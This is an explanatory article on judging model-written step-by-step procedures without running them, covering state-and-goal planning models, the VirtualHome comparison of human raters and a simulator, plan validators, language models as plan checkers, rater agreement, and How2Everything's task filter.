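# Judging model-written procedures without running them: why it is hard, and which tasks resist it

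## What judging a procedure without running it involves

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write step-by-step instructions for almost any goal. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations seek how-to advice. Researchers who want to compare models on this skill, or train models to do it better, have to score the results. Carrying out thousands of procedures, such as replacing a kitchen tap, is impractical, so researchers mostly score the text. Execution-free evaluation means scoring a procedure from its text, without anyone or anything carrying it out. A procedure is an ordered list of actions written to reach a stated goal. *How2Everything* calls the everyday kind "descriptive", as opposed to "executable" procedures, whose correctness can be determined by running them. The scorer may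 be a person, here called a rater, or a language model, here called a judge.

Take a procedure for making a cup of black tea:

1. Boil a kettle of water.
2. Put two teaspoons of tea leaves in a teapot.
3. Pour the water over the leaves.
4. Wait four minutes.
5. Pour the tea through a strainer into a cup.

Most readers would approve this five-line procedure at a glance. But to judge it correctly, they need to know that the kettle works, that the teapot is empty and large enough, and that there is a strainer in the drawer. None of this is in the procedure. Readers assume it from their experience of kitchens, which are similar enough that the assumptions are usually right.

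Some faults in a procedure are visible in its text. *VerifyLLM* (2025), which describes a method for checking a robot's plan before the robot acts, gives an example of a tea-making plan that omits adding tea before the water and pours the tea twice. A careful reader can catch both mistakes without seeing the kitchen, because they lie in how the steps fit together, but can't tell from the plan whether the kettle is broken.

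### Starting state, steps and goal

A state is everything about the situation that determines whether the next step is possible and what that step will change. A step's precondition is what must be true before anyone can take it, and its effect is what it changes. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet.

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, have long written these ideas down exactly. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard version. Call the starting state $s_0$, the steps $a_1, \dots, a_T$, and the set of states that satisfy the goal $G$. A function $\gamma$ gives the state that follows each step, and it has a value only where the step is possible:

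$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

A plan is executable if every step is possible in the state left by the step before. It is valid if it is executable and its last state $s_T$ lies in $G$. In the tea procedure, step 3 needs hot water, leaves in the pot and room for the water. Step 1 supplies the hot water and step 2 the leaves, but the pot must already have room for the water in $s_0$.

Once someone has written down $s_0$, $\gamma$ and $G$, a computer can check a plan exactly without anyone carrying it out. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes a program called VAL, which tests each action's preconditions in turn and then compares the final state with the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also checked model-written plans against hidden formal descriptions, on 50 tasks, and the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the tasks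 that had a solution. Such a program performs an execution check, meaning a test, simulator or real trial that shows whether the procedure reached its goal, but it does so inside a written model of the world.

No such model exists for ordinary instructions. The reader sees the steps $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and a sentence describing the goal, and has to guess the starting state $s_0$ and what the steps do, $\gamma$. A verdict of "this works" therefore means only that the procedure works if those guesses are right.

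### Four difficulties

The difficulties fall into four kinds, depending on which part of the model a reader lacks or which part leaves too much open. This division is an explanatory frame that no study has established, and many real tasks fit more than one kind.

In software, a reader can't see the state that a step depends on. Whether a user can "open the Export menu and choose PDF" depends on the version of the program, the user's permissions and what is already on the screen. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, which looks up a record and passes its identifier to an update or payment tool. If the identifier has gone stale, the later step can be well formed but impossible to carry out, and someone reading that step can't tell.

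When a procedure involves named services, products or laws, effects change over time, so $\gamma$ on the day of writing differs from $\gamma$ on the day of use. In one example from Chang and colleagues, someone selling a share in a jointly owned apartment must wait 30 days for the co-owners to respond. A rater can't work out that number by reasoning and has to look it up for the right country and year.

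Open-ended goals make $G$ large and its boundary unclear. Many itineraries count as a pleasant weekend away, and reasonable people will disagree about which ones do. Even narrow requests can be ambiguous. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had to consider whether an agent has succeeded if the user asked for a restaurant booking through one website and the agent made it through another. They chose the user's main intent as the test, which is sensible but still a convention.

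Finally, the steps may have several valid orders. Tea leaves can go into the pot before or after the kettle boils. In sewing, a single garment can have thousands of valid orders. *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions* (Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to generate every acceptable assembly order for 22 garments. The five shirts and tops averaged about 5,017 orders each, while skirts averaged 3.6. This matters because many evaluators compare a candidate with a reference, a single procedure that they take to be correct. *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark for procedural understanding, instructs its judge to treat the reference as reliable but possibly not the only valid way, so the judge must work out which departures are harmless.

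Researchers have largely stopped using word-overlap scores such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a candidate shares with a reference, because a text can contain the right words without giving a workable procedure. When Geiger and colleagues shuffled the steps of 22 model-written sewing instructions, which made them impossible to follow, the average BLEU score fell only from 0.127 to 0.126.

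### Single steps, the first wrong step and the whole

A reader can judge whether each step is right, find the first wrong step, or judge whether the whole procedure reaches its goal. Someone who does one of these tasks well may not do the others well.

A procedure can be bad even if each of its steps is good. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten work only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Omissions are harder to spot because none of the written steps is wrong. If step 3 is deleted from the tea procedure, every remaining line is still a normal part of making tea, but the cup stays empty. For this reason, Chang and colleagues ask whether the procedure as a whole contains a critical failure, meaning a fault serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable.

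The first wrong step can be hard to locate because the error may not become visible until later. Suppose the goal is tea for four and step 1 calls for half a cup of water. This looks harmless, and a reader may notice the problem only at step 5, when there is nothing left to fill the other cups. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same pattern in chains of reasoning written by language models. A checker that goes through the chain step by step may reject the step where an error becomes visible and miss the step that introduced it.

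One remedy is to set a rule for which error to mark. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators marked the earliest false statement in a model's solution, even if the model later repaired it or a different mistake produced the wrong answer. If a problem gave a height of $R$ and the solution used $2R$ from step 2 onward, step 2 was the first error, even if step 7 contained another. The annotators judged the final answer separately, so a solution could contain a false step and still be marked as having a correct answer. The rule suits physics and mathematics, where a statement is true or false. It works less well for instructions for making tea, where half a cup of water is enough for one person but not for four.

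Judges also find it harder to locate the first mistake than to label individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models assess the individual steps of tool-using agents, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first wrong step only 65.8% of the time. The suggested explanation is that an early mistake causes later ones, so a reader sees many wrong steps and has trouble telling which one caused the rest.

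There is some evidence that people, too, judge single steps differently from whole procedures. Geiger and colleagues recruited 20 people with sewing experience, who rated each step and then the complete instructions. Ratings of whether a step made sense after the previous one had a weak correlation (0.23) with a computed score for correct assembly. Ratings of whether anyone could assemble the garment from the instructions, which matters most to someone sewing it, had almost no correlation with that score (0.05). This evidence is only suggestive, because both correlations are low and the computed score is itself an imperfect measure (its correlation with hand-counted errors was −0.60).

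### Unfollowed instructions and recorded runs

So far the reader has been judging instructions that nobody has followed. A recorded run is the log or screenshots of an attempt that a person or program did carry out, and a reader judges it afterwards without repeating it. Rosset and colleagues, who study agents that operate a computer through its screen, write a run as

$$(s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, \dots, a_T, s_T)$$

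where each $s_t$ is a screenshot. A written procedure is this sequence with every $s$ taken out. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, define an evaluation as a mapping from evidence to judgments. On that definition, a judge that does well on recorded runs has shown little about how it would do on bare instructions, since most of the evidence is gone.

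People sometimes disagree about whether a run succeeded, even when they have the screenshots. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 recorded runs as successes or failures, and pairs of them gave the same label 88.4% of the time.

A recorded run also shows only what happened once, from one starting state, with one follower, while instructions go out to people whose kitchens and computers differ. Followers can also work around faulty steps. Rezaeian and colleagues had agents based on the model GPT-5.4 work from plans that had not been checked in advance. On one set of tool-use tasks, the agents reached the goal in 94% of runs, but every step was possible when the agent tried it in only 47% of runs. At least 47% of all runs therefore succeeded after a step had failed. Similarly, a cook who has no strainer will use a sieve. Whether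 a fault is critical depends partly on who is following the instructions, and someone judging only the text has to guess that as well.

### False passes, false fails and agreement

A reader makes a false pass by scoring a faulty procedure as good, and a false fail by scoring a good one as faulty. Lowering one rate often raises the other, as Rosset and colleagues found on 140 recorded web runs that human raters had labelled. An existing judge built on GPT-4o passed 45% of the runs that the raters had failed, and failed 24% of those they had passed. When the stronger GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o, false passes fell to 10% and false fails rose to 44%. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%, so that figure alone would hide most of the change.

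Rule-based checks tend to be too strict. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of over 1,300 web-agent runs labeled by experts, they reject many runs that the experts accept.

The false-pass rate also depends on whose work is being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalysed runs by four web agents and found that judges wrongly accepted failures more often when the agent was more competent. The sample is small, and the judges were assessing recorded runs, not written instructions. If written instructions behave the same way, a false-pass rate measured on a weak model's procedures will understate the rate for a strong model's.

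All these rates treat some set of human labels as the truth, so it matters how much the human raters agree. Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is a poor measure of this. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that it has no meaningful zero, because raters who guess will still match on many items, and the number of matches depends on the categories. When nearly every procedure is good, two raters who pass almost everything will almost always agree, even if they haven't read the procedures.

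Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a small example that carries over directly. Two raters, Meg and Owen, each read ten procedures and flag those with a critical failure. Meg flags two and Owen flags four, but only one procedure is flagged by both. They give the same label to six of the ten procedures, so percentage agreement is 60% and the observed disagreement, $D_o$, is 0.4. Their 20 labels consist of 6 flags and 14 passes. Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ about 44% of the time, which is the expected disagreement, $D_e$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.4/0.442$, or about 0.095, so the raters'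 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or more and draw tentative conclusions down to about 0.667. When three raters read 200 model-written procedures for Chang and colleagues, alpha was 0.593 on whether a procedure contained any critical failure and 0.307 on where the first failure was. Because agreement on the location was so low, the researchers stopped looking for the first wrong step and scored whole procedures. A higher alpha would have meant more consistent labels, but not necessarily more correct ones, since raters who share the same mistaken picture of the starting state will all pass a procedure that fails.

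## Household plans that people approved and a simulator rejected

VirtualHome is a computer simulation of furnished homes that Xavier Puig and colleagues introduced in 2018. A character in it can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking, opening, grabbing and pouring. Because the simulator can run a plan, its results can be compared with the opinion of someone who has only read the plan. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* and got nearly opposite results from the two methods. The language models they used are long out of date, but the reasons for the disagreement still apply.

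### Two scores for the same plans

Huang and colleagues chose 88 household tasks, including "brush teeth", "make popcorn" and "give milk to cat". For each task, they gave a model one worked example of a different task, followed by the new task's name, and had it write the steps. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, averaged nearly ten steps per plan.

The researchers scored the plans in two ways. One was executability, which is whether the simulator can run a plan from start to finish. The simulator must recognise every action and object, and each step must be possible when the character reaches it. The researchers averaged this score over seven simulated homes. Executability doesn't measure whether a plan achieves its goal, so a plan that only has the character walk around the house can score perfectly.

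People judged correctness, meaning whether a plan completes the task, because there are many good ways to do most household tasks. Ten raters read each plan and answered yes or no. They also rated plans that people had written for VirtualHome, without knowing the source of any plan.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39.40% | 29.25% |
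| GPT-3 (175 billion), free wording | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), translated into allowed actions | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| People | 100.00% | 70.05% |

Raters approved 78% of GPT-3's plans, a larger share than they approved of the human-written plans, but the simulator could run fewer than 8% of GPT-3's plans. GPT-3's lead over people is weak evidence that its plans were better. The lead could be chance, given standard errors of 6.4 and 5.4 percentage points, and the people had to write their plans in an interface that offered only VirtualHome's own actions. For example, one person's plan for giving milk to a cat pours the milk into a plate and ends by touching and scrubbing the cat. The gap between 78% and 8% is far too large to be chance, and it has more than one cause.

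### Why the raters and the simulator disagreed

Much of the gap comes from wording, because a single phrase that VirtualHome can't execute makes the whole plan fail. GPT-3's popcorn plan includes "Wait for popcorn to pop", which anyone could follow, but VirtualHome has no action for waiting. In another example, a model writes "open TV" when the simulator's command is "switch on TV".

Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by translating the plans. Each time GPT-3 proposed a step, a smaller language model compared it with all 47,522 steps VirtualHome allows and helped pick one close in meaning. GPT-3 then saw the translated step before it wrote the next one. The researchers also replaced the fixed worked example with one for a similar task. Together these changes raised executability from 7.79% to 73.05%. With the other changes but no translation, executability was 36.04%, so translation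 accounted for more than half of the gain.

After translation had put every step in a form that the simulator accepts, about 27% of plans still failed. These failures must have had causes other than wording, such as a closed fridge or an object that wasn't in that particular home.

Translation also made some plans worse. The share that raters judged correct fell from 77.86% to 66.13%, with a similar drop for Codex, another model in the study. Some steps, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, combine several actions and have no single equivalent in VirtualHome. Other plans stopped early because the simulator had nothing close to the next step. In one translated plan for brushing teeth, the character finds the toothbrush, turns to it, points at it and washes it.

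The raters also judged the plans by a different standard from the simulator's. On the questionnaire, they had to say whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario". They were told that there was no correct answer and that they should follow their first intuition. In terms of the state-and-goal model, the raters had to decide whether the plan works from at least one plausible starting state, while the simulator ran it from the starting states of seven particular homes.

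In GPT-3's breakfast plan, the character walks to the kitchen, finds cereal, pours it into a bowl and then pours in milk without first taking it out of the fridge. A rater can reasonably imagine a carton on the table and approve the plan. If the milk is in a closed fridge, a simulator rejects the plan because the character can't pour the milk. Both verdicts are correct, because the rater judges whether the plan makes sense and the simulator checks whether each step can be carried out.

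Even so, some raters were probably too generous. Huang and colleagues noticed plans from smaller models, such as GPT-2, that left out obvious actions or merely restated the task. For "go to sleep", one plan was the single step "go to bed". The researchers suggest that such plans sometimes misled raters, who may overlook the same common-sense actions that the plan omits. They formed this impression from reading the plans and didn't measure how often it happened. Raters could plausibly make the same mistake with better plans, because people open fridges without thinking about it and may not notice when a plan leaves out that step.

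### Plans that ran but missed the goal

The simulator's score was not necessarily better than people's judgment. The simulator could run 39% of the plans from GPT-2, five times the share for GPT-3, but most of those GPT-2 plans repeated the worked example from the prompt. If the task is to clean the sink and the model copies an example plan for reading a novel, the plan runs without a fault but doesn't clean the sink.

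Executability becomes even less useful as a score once a system uses it to select plans. In *Parsel*, by Zelikman and colleagues (2022), a language model writes a small program that produces a household plan. The researchers ran the candidates in VirtualHome and kept only plans that executed. Their comparison plans, modeled on those of Huang and colleagues, were executable too, so the simulator's test couldn't separate the two methods. They therefore asked 20 people to rank the plans by how accurately they accomplished the task, and people ranked the Parsel plan higher in 69% of comparisons. Zelikman and colleagues point out that checking that a plan can run is easy, but checking that it is correct is harder because realistic tasks usually have many valid solutions.

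For the same reason, researchers can't judge a plan just by comparing it with a reference. Huang and colleagues tried this by measuring the longest sequence of steps that two plans share in the same order, as a fraction of the longer plan. Even two human plans for the same task never scored above 0.489, so a good plan could lose half its marks for differing from the reference.

A better option is to write down the goal as well and have the simulator check whether the plan meets it. In *Tree-Planner*, Hu, Mu and colleagues (2023) did this for 35 VirtualHome tasks in four homes. They ran human-written plans and recorded the conditions that held afterwards, such as the television being on. Two graduate students checked that these conditions matched the tasks. The most successful version of the planning system could back up and try another step after a failure. Its plans ran 88% of the time but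 met every goal condition only 42% of the time. When Hu and colleagues reran the earlier method of Huang and colleagues with a newer version of GPT-3, 16% of the plans ran and 1% reached the goal.

These goal checks also wrongly fail some plans, because they cover only the successes that the simulator's builders provided for. Hu and colleagues inspected failures from one version of their system and labelled roughly a fifth of them "semantically correct", meaning that the plan made sense although the run had failed.

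### Finding the missing step by calculation

An evaluator doesn't need a simulated house to catch the unopened fridge, only written preconditions and effects. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, set out the standard notation for these, called STRIPS, in which a state $s$ is a set of facts. Each action $a$ has a set of preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, a set of facts that it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and a set of facts that it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. The action is possible if all its preconditions are in $s$, and the next state is then

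$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

In words, remove the facts that the action makes false, add those that it makes true, and leave everything else alone.

Suppose the goal is to have the milk in hand and the fridge closed. The character starts at the kitchen door with empty hands, and the milk is in the closed fridge. Four actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
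|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to fridge | at door | at fridge | at door |
| Open fridge | at fridge, fridge closed | fridge open | fridge closed |
| Grab milk | at fridge, fridge open, milk in fridge, hands empty | holding milk | milk in fridge, hands empty |
| Close fridge | at fridge, fridge open | fridge closed | fridge open |

A model proposes three steps: walk to the fridge, grab the milk, close the fridge. Most people would do exactly what is needed if they read this, and many would approve it. A validator, meaning a plan-checking program such as VAL, starts from

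$$s_0 = \{\text{at door, fridge closed, milk in fridge, hands empty}\}$$

Walking to the fridge is possible, and it produces

$$s_1 = \{\text{at fridge, fridge closed, milk in fridge, hands empty}\}$$

The validator then compares the preconditions of "grab milk" with this state:

$$\text{pre}(\text{grab milk}) \setminus s_1 = \{\text{fridge open}\}$$

The plan fails at step 2 because one precondition, "fridge open", is missing. Only the action "open fridge" makes it true, and that action is possible in $s_1$. If that step is inserted, the character can grab the milk and close the fridge, and the final state contains both goal facts. The work of checking a plan grows only with the number of steps multiplied by the number of facts, so a computer can check very long plans quickly.

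The same calculation can be used to check separately whether a plan is executable and whether it succeeds. If the repaired plan leaves out "close fridge", every remaining step is possible, but the fridge is still open at the end, so the plan misses its goal.

Whether a plan works also depends on the starting state. If the fridge is already open, the original three-step plan is valid and the repaired plan fails, because "open fridge" requires a closed fridge. A person would skip the unnecessary step, but these rules don't allow that.

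### Language models as plan checkers

Once the prompt includes the rules, a judge has the same information as a validator. Its mistakes can't then come from being unable to see the kitchen, so this is a good test of whether it can follow a plan from start to finish.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) built such a test from two standard planning puzzles. In Blocksworld, a hand stacks coloured blocks one at a time, and in Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. Programs generated about 26,250 prompts covering eight kinds of question and checked the answers. For plan checking, the model had to state whether a plan reached its goal. If the answer was no, it also had to identify either the first impossible step and one of its unmet preconditions, or a goal condition the plan didn't meet.

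GPT-4, added in a later version, checked 58.6% of 600 Blocksworld plans correctly but wrote a valid plan only 34.3% of the time. The checking score is a little better than it looks, because a "no" counted only if GPT-4 gave the right reason. When asked to describe the state after a series of possible actions, GPT-4 was right only 31.8% of the time. A validator has to track the state at every step, so GPT-4 probably reached many of its verdicts some other way.

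Checking could still be useful if it helped a model fix its own work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 solved a problem, then judged its own answer in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with the same loop using a program that always judges correctly, which for planning was the validator VAL. They used 100 problems of each kind, including Blocksworld, a number puzzle called Game of 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours.

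| Problem | First answer correct | After self-checking | With a reliable checker | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four problems, mainly because GPT-4 replaced correct answers with wrong ones. On Blocksworld, the score rose from 40% to 55%. For the results in the table, the reliable checker reported only whether each answer was right. When VAL also identified the first error in a Blocksworld plan, the score rose to 87%.

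Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle as Blocksworld with unhelpful names for its actions and facts. The change makes no difference to VAL, but GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 correct plans. Its overall accuracy was 79.6%, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. GPT-4 seems to have relied on the familiar meanings of words like "stack" and "block" as well as on the stated rules. Stechly and colleagues also found that its criticisms of plans were often wrong about whether a precondition was met.

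Researchers at IBM split the calculation into separate skills to see which parts are hard for models. *ACPBench* (2024) tested 22 language models and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models on seven skills. The questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, which makes guessing easy. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues replaced them with 1,040 open questions and added an eighth skill, choosing a next action that brings the goal closer. They used programs to mark the answers of 15 models.

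The researchers made each plan-checking question by replacing one action in a valid plan with an impossible one. The model had to give the position of the first impossible step. The best model, o1-mini, got 78% right. GPT-4o got 62% and o1-preview got 26%, but 86% of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by exactly one. That model may often have identified the bad step but miscounted its position.

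Models were better at predicting what a single action changes, with a top score of 89%. They were much worse at listing every action that is possible in a given state, where no model scored above 44%, although a single missing or invented action made the whole answer wrong. The researchers capped most answers at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left the reasoning models little room to work through a problem. The scores are a poor guide to what even these models, from 2024 and 2025, could do with a higher limit.

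In a smaller experiment in the same study, Kokel and colleagues added a full formal description of each puzzle to the usual prompt, which described it in ordinary English. DeepSeek V3's average score across the eight skills rose from 39% to 47%, and its score for finding the first impossible step rose from 56% to 61%. With the exact rules, the model still made many mistakes that a validator would not.

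Newer models are far better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234. With all the names in the tasks replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152.

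Corrêa and colleagues tested models on writing plans, not judging them. But some of the valid plans ran to several hundred steps, and it is hard to see how a model could write one without tracking the state accurately. GPT-4's results as a checker therefore probably understate how well current models can check plans when they have complete rules.

### Getting the rules for a household task

Before a validator can check household instructions, someone has to write a table like the one for the fridge, and a new task may need new objects and actions. If language models could write these tables reliably, a validator could use them to check the instructions.

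*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) tests parts of this work in VirtualHome and in BEHAVIOR, a second household simulator. In one test, 18 models had to turn an ordinary instruction into formal goal conditions. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in VirtualHome and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in BEHAVIOR. In another test, models had to give the preconditions and effects of each action. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) reports results on this second test for two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. Even with the study's proposed method, only 56% to 58% of their predictions were correct.

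Larger models may well do better, but errors in the rules are a particular problem because the validator can't detect them. Suppose a model omits the rules that the fridge must be open before someone can grab the milk or close the fridge. The validator will then apply the remaining rules correctly and pass the original three-step plan.

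## How2Everything: which tasks its builders removed, and why

A validator needs written rules, and for most everyday tasks nobody has written them. In February 2026, Chang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Maryland instead scored procedures by reading them, but chose and rewrote the tasks so that the reader would have less to guess. They did much of the choosing with a task filter, a set of rules for deciding which tasks to keep in a benchmark. On one sample of web pages, the filter removed about 65% of the procedures that reached it.

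### From web pages to a benchmark

The researchers started with a large public collection of web pages. They used automatic classifiers to find tutorials and how-to guides and sort them by subject, then sampled 980,000 pages evenly from 14 topics, including food, law, health and religion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the reading and rewriting in the later stages, at a cost of $5,717.

1. Extraction: GPT-4.1 looked on each page for a sequence of at least three steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. If it found one, it wrote out the goal and the steps, with one concrete action per step.
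2. Simple rules: a program kept only procedures of 5 to 15 steps, so that no task would be too simple or too complicated. It also dropped very repetitive procedures, for example if 40% or more of the two-word sequences repeated earlier ones.
3. Task filter: GPT-4.1 compared each goal and its steps with six categories and rejected any procedure that fully matched at least one of them.
4. Rewriting: GPT-4.1 made each goal more specific and reduced the steps to a single route.
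5. Resource lists: GPT-4.1 listed the tools, ingredients, places and other outside things that the steps mention.
6. Final validation: GPT-4.1 answered four questions about each item. Do the steps achieve the goal? Do they form one line without branches? Are they free of specific entities that need outside context? Are they largely the only way to reach the goal with the listed resources?

The pipeline produced 351,162 procedures from about 189,000 websites. Chang and colleagues drew 500 from each topic to make a 7,000-item benchmark, How2Bench, and kept the rest for training models. Each tested model receives a goal, a resource list and a number of steps. A judge compares the model's answer with the reference procedure from the web page.

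### Tasks that are hard to judge from text

The researchers settled on the six categories after several rounds of inspecting their data. Four of them closely match the difficulties of hidden state, changing effects, open-ended goals and multiple valid orders.

Interface tasks require someone to click, type or run commands in a particular website, app or terminal. Chang and colleagues removed them because each step depends on what is on the screen, including the buttons and menu names. A reader can't see these, and a redesign can make correct instructions wrong. The category is broad enough to include a one-line command that installs a Python package, which a reader who knows Python can usually judge from the text. *StepBench*, whose looser filter kept 6,944 of 10,305 candidate procedures, includes tasks such as blurring the background in a Zoom call.

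Named-entity tasks are about a specific person, organisation, website, program or branded product. The examples in the filter's prompt include making a pivot table in Microsoft Excel and recreating an actress's hairstyle from her recent film. Whether such instructions are correct often depends on when someone follows them and what they have access to. A rater who hasn't seen the film can't tell whether the hairstyle steps are right, even if they look sensible. The Excel example is also an interface task, so the two categories overlap.

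Open-ended creative tasks, such as writing a poem about autumn or choosing colours that feel like early spring, have many very different acceptable results, and Chang and colleagues argue that taste decides which ones are good. Their judge looks for critical failures, such as a missing prerequisite or a contradiction. Instructions for writing a poem can contain no such failure and still lead to a dull poem.

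Non-sequential tasks are lists whose items mostly don't need a fixed order. In one example, the steps include donating old clothes, selling unused gadgets and tidying the kitchen cabinets. The researchers call such lists "ill-posed" for step-by-step evaluation. This is a weaker reason than the other three, because independent steps are easier to check for harm or irrelevance when a reader doesn't have to track the state from one step to the next. Omissions are harder to judge. Someone who donates clothes and tidies the cabinets has decluttered to some extent. No rule determines whether the list also needed to include selling the gadgets, and a reference procedure is little help in deciding.

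### A category with a better test, and a category of bad data

Chang and colleagues removed pure mathematics because a computer can check the solution to a problem like $2x + 5 = 15$ exactly, which is a better test than asking a judge to look for critical failures. Little is lost by leaving these tasks out, since other benchmarks cover mathematics well. Some interface tasks could be tested in a similar way, because a program can run a terminal command and inspect the result, even if someone reading the command can't be sure what it will do on a given machine.

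The sixth category, unreasonable procedures, is meant to catch bad data. It covers steps that contradict each other, can't be carried out or leave out something essential. The judge treats the reference as a correct procedure, so faulty instructions from the web could make it fail good answers and pass bad ones.

Applying this criterion is itself an execution-free evaluation, which GPT-4.1 had to do without a reference. Its mistakes would be systematic, because it is likely to keep a faulty procedure that reads well and may remove a correct one that looks odd. The researchers give "How to fail an exam" as an example of a nonsensical item. The goal is strange, but someone could certainly write steps that achieve it.

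Chang and colleagues later had GPT-4.1 review the finished benchmark, and it accepted 96.6% of the references as valid. This is weak evidence that the references are correct, because the same model had already extracted, filtered, rewritten and validated them.

### How much the filter removed

The researchers also measured how many pages survived the first three stages, using separate samples of about 140,000 pages of each type (about 122,000 for academic pages). Dividing the third percentage in each row by the second gives the share of procedures that survived the task filter, and the last column gives the share it removed.

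| Type of page | After extraction | After simple rules | After task filter | Removed by task filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials and how-to guides | 86.87% | 70.46% | 24.46% | 65% |
| Non-fiction writing | 33.65% | 24.80% | 13.65% | 45% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 49.02% | 31.75% | 17.67% | 44% |
| Personal blogs | 34.48% | 25.41% | 14.26% | 44% |
| Knowledge articles | 35.47% | 23.72% | 16.54% | 30% |
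| Academic writing | 29.20% | 23.21% | 16.29% | 30% |

For tutorials, the calculation is

$$1 - \frac{24.46}{70.46} \approx 0.65$$

In the sample of 140,000 tutorial pages, about 98,600 procedures reached the filter and about 34,200 passed it. The simple rules had removed only about 19% of the procedures that reached them.

Tutorials lost a larger share of their procedures to the filter than any other type of page. This could be because tutorials often explain particular programs and products, but Chang and colleagues don't report how many procedures each criterion removed, so either interface tasks or unordered lists may account for most of the loss. The researchers could have counted the removals by category, because GPT-4.1 had to list the matching categories each time it rejected a procedure, though some procedures would be counted more than once. They also don't report comparing the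 filter's decisions with human decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

The tutorial yields also don't fit the size of the final collection. At a yield of 24.46%, 980,000 pages would give about 240,000 procedures, and final validation could only reduce that number. The reported total is 351,162, or 35.8% of the pages. Chance can't explain the gap, since sampling error on 140,000 pages is only about a tenth of a percentage point. Both 140,000 and 980,000 divide evenly by 14, which suggests equal sampling by topic in both cases, so a different mix of topics probably doesn't explain it either. The totals would fit if some pages supplied several procedures, but the published extraction prompt has room for only one per page. Chang and colleagues also report 252,000 requests to GPT-4.1, about one for every four pages, which is puzzling because extraction alone required the model to process every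 page.

The 65% figure therefore applies to the sample, not the full run. If each page supplied at most one procedure, the filter removed at most 64% in the full run, even if every page reached it. If the first two stages kept 70.46% of pages, as in the sample, the filter and final validation together removed about 49% of what remained. The filter may have removed a large part of the material, but the paper doesn't give enough information to say exactly how much.

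### Narrowing the tasks that were left

A procedure that passed the filter could still have many good alternatives. Chang and colleagues describe a pipeline that "extracts and rewrites" procedures (abstract of the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), and the rewriting changes what the benchmark tests.

A web page about making tea might tell readers to gather their supplies, boil a kettle, use a bag or loose leaves, avoid steeping the tea for too long, and add milk if they like. The rewriting rules remove the gathering step, because the resources are assumed to be at hand, and the milk, because it is optional. They require a choice between the bag and the leaves. The warning about steeping must either become a positive action, such as waiting four minutes, or be removed. GPT-4.1 then has to rewrite the goal so that the remaining steps are "the only valid and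 sufficient way" to reach it. The result might be "Brew a cup of black tea from loose leaves in a teapot, steeping it for four minutes."

An answer that used a teabag would have met the original goal of making tea. It doesn't meet the new goal, and the judge can mark it wrong without deciding whether teabags are an acceptable alternative. The set of final states that satisfy the goal, $G$, is now smaller and has a clearer boundary.

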